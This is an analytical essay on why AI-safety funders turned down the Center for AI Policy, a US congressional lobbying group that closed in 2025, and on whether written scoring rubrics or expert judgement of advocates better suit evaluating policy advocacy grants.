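AI governance has no permanent public evaluator, so an organisation's survival depends on the private judgement of a few funders, who rarely explain a refusal in public. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is an unusually well-documented exception. After it ran out of money in 2025, its former head published the refusals it had received, and a former employee wrote a separate account of what had gone wrong.

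### What the Center for AI Policy could show

CAIP lobbied the US Congress for about two years. It wanted a law that would license developers of the most powerful AI models and have independent auditors test those models. It also drafted smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and gave eight briefings, which reached over 150 congressional staff. Congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills three times, including one edit that gave a safety office more powers and another that made safety officials financially independent. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases.

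The meeting count is the weakest part of this record. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012), a paper on campaigning for public health, calls such counts necessary but not sufficient, because they may reveal little about whether an advocate changed a policymaker's attitudes or actions. Calculating the cost per result doesn't help much either, because a funder can't tell whether the figure is good without knowing what other groups spend to get the same results. CAIP's former head puts its cost at about $2 million, which is nearly $5,000 per meeting if the meetings were all it achieved, or about $670,000 per edited bill if the edits were all it achieved.

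The edits are real outcomes, and an evaluator could check whether CAIP prompted them by comparing drafts from before and after its comments, then asking the drafters who else had suggested the changes. The endorsements show that three offices thought CAIP's support was worth advertising. The former employee adds that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more co-sponsors, but a popular bill would attract many endorsements and co-sponsors even if endorsements had no effect.

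The former employee nevertheless says "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact. CAIP was mostly building relationships that it expected to use at a critical moment, and it closed before one came. It also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee would not blame a funder for holding these failings against CAIP, and came to give them more weight after hearing from several people who knew the funding world.

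### How the funders explained their refusals

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave the fullest explanation. In its email, it praised CAIP's policy thinking but concluded that CAIP's "counterfactual impact" did not clear an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups of CAIP's legal type. It doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". It thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed but still not strong enough.

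That legal type, a 501(c)(4), may lobby much more freely than an ordinary American charity, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax and many foundations cannot give to it. The former employee's best guess is that direct advocacy gets about 2.5 per cent of AI safety funding, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, though the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent. An advocacy group can therefore lose to others competing for this money even if it would do more good than a research group funded from a larger pot.

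Longview Philanthropy told CAIP that it was "doing good work", but that AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. Macroscopic Ventures wrote that it had decided against a grant after consulting some of its advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP earlier, but some of its advisers later preferred other US policy groups. None of these explanations included a score, a benchmark or a comparison with a named rival.

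All this comes from a rejected applicant who had just lost his organisation. He reproduced the emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview, and sent a draft of his criticism to the five largest funders so they could correct it. But the emails may leave out the funders' most important reasons. A grantmaker who doubts a director's competence, or who has heard complaints from congressional staff, may not want to put that in writing.

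At least one major donor also told him that it tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing, which gives some idea of what "counterfactual impact" might mean. He replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good.

If a licensing law would be worth 100 units and CAIP raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point, CAIP's expected contribution is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units. If another group raises the chance of a law worth 5 units by 8 percentage points, its expected contribution is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 units, so CAIP looks like the better grant. But if CAIP raises the chance of its law by only a fifth of a percentage point, its contribution falls to 0.2 units, half that of the other group. A funder could not tell from any record of meetings whether the effect was a half or a fifth of a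 percentage point, and so has to guess. Open Philanthropy's conclusion was reasonable, but the applicant could have argued with it more usefully if he had known its guess.

The number of refusals also makes the evidence against CAIP look stronger than it is. Suppose each funder would refuse 60 per cent of effective advocacy groups, because money is scarce, and 90 per cent of ineffective ones. Someone who initially thought CAIP had a 50 per cent chance of being effective would lower that to 40 per cent after one refusal, and to about 16 per cent after four independent refusals. But funders talk to each other and ask the same people for advice. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that he or she was not a Washington insider and had relied mainly on what people there said. If the other funders relied on the same few people, four refusals are little more evidence than one.

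### Stated criteria and private predictions

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* for AI governance work lists six main considerations:

- **Theory of change:** whether the project has a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.
- **Track record:** whether the applicant has managed similar projects well or shows promise.
- **Strategic judgment:** whether the applicant makes sensible decisions under uncertainty.
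- **Project risks:** whether the applicant has identified the main ways the project could fail or do harm.
- **Cost-effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable for the goals.
- **Scale:** whether the grant is a suitable size, typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first one.

These are sensible questions, and an applicant could use them to find the weak points in a proposal, but they are much less useful for predicting the funder's decision. Open Philanthropy assessed applications "holistically" and gave the criteria no weights. It aimed to process first-stage applications within three weeks and did not plan to give feedback on most of them. Lobbying was not among the six subject areas it listed, so an advocacy group could not learn from the page how many edited bills would count as a good track record.

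Longview publishes a list of questions it considers, and says that when it recommends a grant, it gives donors numerical predictions of the main outcomes. These are better than a general statement of confidence because donors can check them later. CAIP's former head asks whether Longview makes the same predictions for applicants it turns down. If it doesn't, it can learn whether it is too optimistic about its grantees, but not whether it is choosing the right ones.

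At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead investigator rates each grant application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own ratings. The fund makes the grant if the average meets a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the system. A single number makes it easy to rank applications, but it does not show why an applicant got a 2 instead of a 3. One manager might have doubted that the law the group supported would pass, while another disliked the tone of the group's press releases.

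### The argument for written rubrics

CAIP's former head wants funders to replace such overall impressions with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with the points each is worth and what an applicant must do to earn them. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties in the western United States. In these competitions, a programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. If a criterion couldn't be measured with a number, the rubric broke it into parts and described each one. Independent judges decided which parts an applicant had satisfied, and the organisers averaged their ratings and published the scores.

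His main argument is that a rubric makes a grantmaker's biases harder to hide. A grantmaker can still give a high score to a weak applicant they like, but only by falsely stating that it meets the criteria, which most people who work for charities would be uncomfortable doing. If the rubric is published, outsiders can also criticise its criteria. He objects, for instance, to one foundation's published weights, which gave five times as many points for having disabled people among an applicant's leaders as for showing that anyone needed the project.

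Applicants would benefit too. If he had known in 2023 what results funders expected, he might have told them the budget was too small, or changed CAIP's work to deliver those results. Funders could still overrule a score if they wrote down why it was misleading in that case.

The cost seems manageable. He estimates that Open Philanthropy gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance and that a foundation's overheads typically come to 11 to 15 per cent of its grants. If it spent 5 per cent of overheads of 12 per cent on designing and explaining rubrics, it would have

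$100 million × 0.12 × 0.05 = $600,000 a year,

enough for a couple of full-time staff. The funder has since grown. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, although half of that was for GiveWell's recommended health charities.

### Would a homelessness rubric work for lobbying?

Homelessness services produce many results that funders can score. If one programme finds permanent homes for 60 per cent of its 200 clients in a year and another for 30 per cent of its 200, the first will house about 60 more people. That gap is over six times its standard error, so the weaker programme will almost never come out ahead by luck.

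Advocacy groups have far fewer results. If two groups differ just as much in ability, one might secure an average of three edits to bills every two years and the other 1.5. If the edits come at random times, the weaker group will do at least as well as the stronger one in about 32 per cent of two-year periods, so a rubric that awarded points for edits would often rank them wrongly. The designer could add more common results, such as meetings, but these are weaker evidence of influence. Scoring the quality of meetings as well, as the former head suggests, would reduce cheating, but edits would still be just as rare.

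People also agree more about the value of housing someone than about the value of a clause in a bill. CAIP would count a stronger federal safety office as a success, but a donor who fears premature regulation might count it as a failure. People disagree about messaging too. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was confusing the public by mixing up unreliable AI with AI that might deceive and kill everyone. CAIP's leaders thought it reasonable to mention lesser risks to congressional staff, and pointed to articles in which CAIP had been open about the risk of extinction. Two people scoring the same article for "clear public communication" could therefore give it opposite scores.

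The weights would be just as contentious. A research group might get 9 out of 10 for analysis and 4 for access to lawmakers, while an advocacy group gets 5 and 8. If analysis carries 60 per cent of the weight, the research group wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If access carries 60 per cent, the advocacy group wins by 6.8 to 6.0. The rubric can't settle how much advocacy the field needs, which is what CAIP and its funders mainly disagreed about, but an advocacy group could see from the weights that a funder preferred analysis. The former head accepts that funders may have different priorities, and suggests that each grantmaker could publish their own.

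So only parts of the homelessness model transfer. A funder could score what it can observe before any law passes, such as whether the group's plan names the bill and the committee, whether anyone on its staff has drafted legislation, and how many of ten congressional offices chosen by the funder remember the group and have used its advice. The funder should estimate separately how likely the law is to pass and how valuable it would be, and write down its reasoning. Two grantmakers who disagree about a group overall would then know whether they disagree about its competence or about the law.

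### Judging the advocate instead of the campaign

The best case for relying on informal judgement is *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former head of policy at the Open Society Institute. It argues that funders should mostly stop evaluating particular campaigns and instead evaluate the people who run them.

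Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades on research, coalitions and grassroots organising, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions, with tradable permits, campaigned in much the same way for over a decade. They had money, a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and the backing of large businesses, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck. If so, a funder who judged the campaigns by their results would have copied one and abandoned the other for no good reason.

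Copying a successful campaign is risky because opponents learn. Flooding Congress with telephone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became almost useless when everybody did it. An advocate who follows a detailed plan may do worse than one who notices when a plan has stopped working. Teles and Schmitt therefore want funders to look for *strategic capacity*, the ability to read political changes, understand the opposition and adapt. A grantmaker can assess this by reading what the group writes, watching how it responds to setbacks, and finding out whom policymakers and other advocates trust. Teles and Schmitt also advise funders to make many different bets and to judge the whole set over as long a period as possible.

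Teles explained the role of luck more vividly in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a consultancy's look back at the article. He compared advocacy to a revolver with 20,000 chambers and a single bullet, which somebody spins and fires every day. The advocate has to have the bullet ready, but the spin mostly decides when it hits. He did not mean the number literally. If it were right, though, a group that did everything well for two years would have a 3.6 per cent chance of success, and even after ten years the chance would be only

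1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^3,650 ≈ 17 per cent.

A dozen such groups working on unrelated issues for ten years would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, so it makes sense to judge grants together. But the combined result does not show which of the groups without a success were ready but unlucky and which were never ready. To find that out, the funder still has to judge each group.

Teles and Schmitt's argument rests on experience. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired their article but noted that it had little data and few citations. Its evidence that trained judgement works is also selective. Teles and Schmitt cite conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work and trusted their own opinions, and consider the approach "vindicated many times over". Testing that claim would also require counting the foundations that did the same and achieved nothing.

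Professional evaluators have objected that advocacy is easier to evaluate than the article suggests. One replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluators already help advocates state their assumptions about how change will happen, then check with them later which were wrong. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) argues that both the process and the outcomes of advocacy can be evaluated in ways that help with learning and accountability, and uses a business advocacy programme in Tanzania as its example. Teles also accepts some measurement. In the Firetail interview, he distinguished measuring to improve one's own work from measuring to satisfy an auditor, and feared that the first would turn into the second once a donor started looking.

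### Whose judgement?

Open Philanthropy's doubt about CAIP's "political aptitudes" is the kind of judgement that Teles and Schmitt recommend, but they say the person making it should be close to the politics and have spent years earning the trust of the people involved. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who knows which informants exaggerate and can learn something even from their lies. An adviser who defers to unnamed people in Washington does not meet that standard.

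CAIP's former head believes that few AI safety grantmakers know Congress. He looked up the staff of the five largest funders and counted about four people with an academic-style research background for every political advocate. He also found essentially nobody working on AI safety grants who had been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He relied on online profiles and institutional biographies, which can miss relevant experience, and his own background is in advocacy. Still, his recommendation that funders hire people who know Congress follows from Teles and Schmitt's argument. They disagree about formal scores, which Teles and Schmitt distrust and he wants funders to use more.

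The two approaches also work better together. Teles and Schmitt admit that peers who compete for money may judge each other too harshly, that friends judge too kindly, and that all advocates exaggerate their own importance. AI governance has a handful of funders and many friendships, so a group's reputation may depend heavily on a few conversations. A grantmaker can correct for some of this by giving more weight to praise from a rival and criticism from a friend. It would be better still to ask congressional staff, who don't compete for the grant, and to write down each answer before discussing it with colleagues. At Coefficient Giving, where two people can now approve a typical grant, such notes would let someone else see what the decision was based on.

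CAIP would have been hard to judge even under ideal conditions. Funders had only two years to see how it adapted, and much of what they could see was its early hiring mistakes and the restructuring after them. According to the former employee, some of that restructuring helped, but it also left some people in the wrong jobs. A grantmaker could fairly have seen this either as a young group learning or as evidence that its leaders were not good at choosing staff. The grantmaker would have learned more about CAIP's political skill by calling 15 of the offices it had briefed than from either interpretation.

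One grantmaker once suggested comparing projects by how many microdooms they would avert per dollar. By 2025 he had concluded that correct estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to make "best guess qualitative judgements". CAIP's former head replied that a funder who cannot estimate a project's value even to the nearest factor of ten has no good basis for choosing between projects. That goes too far, because a grantmaker choosing between two groups that campaign for the same law can have good reason to favour the more competent one without knowing whether the law would avert 10 microdooms or 1,000. The law's value is the same for both groups. The objection is much stronger when the choice is between a research group and an advocacy group, because the value of their work may differ by an amount the funder cannot estimate.

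### What other donors can tell

People who give their own money usually know less than these funders. Future Matters interviewed 22 major donors, and 13 of them (59 per cent) could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Even if the 22 were a random sample of such donors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 77 per cent, so the result shows that the problem is common but not that most donors have it.

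The shares were 67 per cent among the six who worked at leading AI companies and 56 per cent among the other 16, which is far too close to suggest that working at an AI company makes a difference. Future Matters also has an interest in what donors think because it raises money from them, including $301,600 from Founders Pledge.

A donor who cannot tell what works may sensibly leave the decision to a fund. The alternative is to pay somebody to investigate. CAIP's former head suggests that an analyst could write criteria and run one round of grants for about $50,000, and that this might be worthwhile for a donor with as little as $100,000 to give. His example assumes that the analyst would find a grant twice as good as the one the donor would otherwise have made. After paying the analyst, the donor would have $50,000 left to give, and

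$50,000 × 2 = $100,000,

so the donor would only break even. With $1 million to give, the analyst would need to improve the grants by just over 5 per cent. Donors with $100,000 would do better to share an analyst between several of them, or to ask a fund what it predicted for its past grants and how those predictions turned out.

### Funders' reviews of their own grants

Funders publish a good deal about their decisions, much of it written before the results are known. Founders Pledge, for example, gives its reasons for individual AI policy grants. In explaining a grant for polling and press work in the UK, it argues that the country's AI safety institutions are politically vulnerable and that defending them now costs far less than rebuilding them later. A reviewer in 2028 might find that ministers had tried to close the institutions and backed down after newspapers reported the polling,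 which would suggest that the grant may have helped. But if nobody had tried to close them, the reviewer couldn't tell from their survival whether the polling was useful.

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes lists of its grants and has described the projects it would fund with a little more money. It has also published anonymised examples of applications it narrowly rejected, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. These examples are particularly useful because they show outsiders where the fund's funding threshold lies. To find out whether that threshold is in the right place, someone would have to check two or three years later what became of the projects on either side of it.

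Such a review can be simple. Teles recommends following the example of armies, which write an "after action report" on every operation, whether it went well or badly. A funder could pick ten AI policy grants and ten refusals from 2023 at random, reread the reasons it recorded at the time, and ask what it got wrong. The refusals should be included because a fund that checks only its grants will never notice the good groups it turned away. Someone who did not make the decisions should choose the sample and speak to the officials concerned.

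CAIP would make a good first case because its closure allows a partial test of the funders' judgement. If its counterfactual impact was low because other groups could do the same work, those groups should have taken over some of its contacts and proposals by now. The former employee thought in 2025 that no other advocacy group was drafting a comparable licensing law. A reviewer could check whether any has done so since, then call 30 of the offices CAIP used to brief and ask who advises them on AI now. The refusals would look right if most offices named another group they found at least as useful. If most had stopped hearing from anyone about catastrophic risks, the funders would have reason to think their standard was too high.
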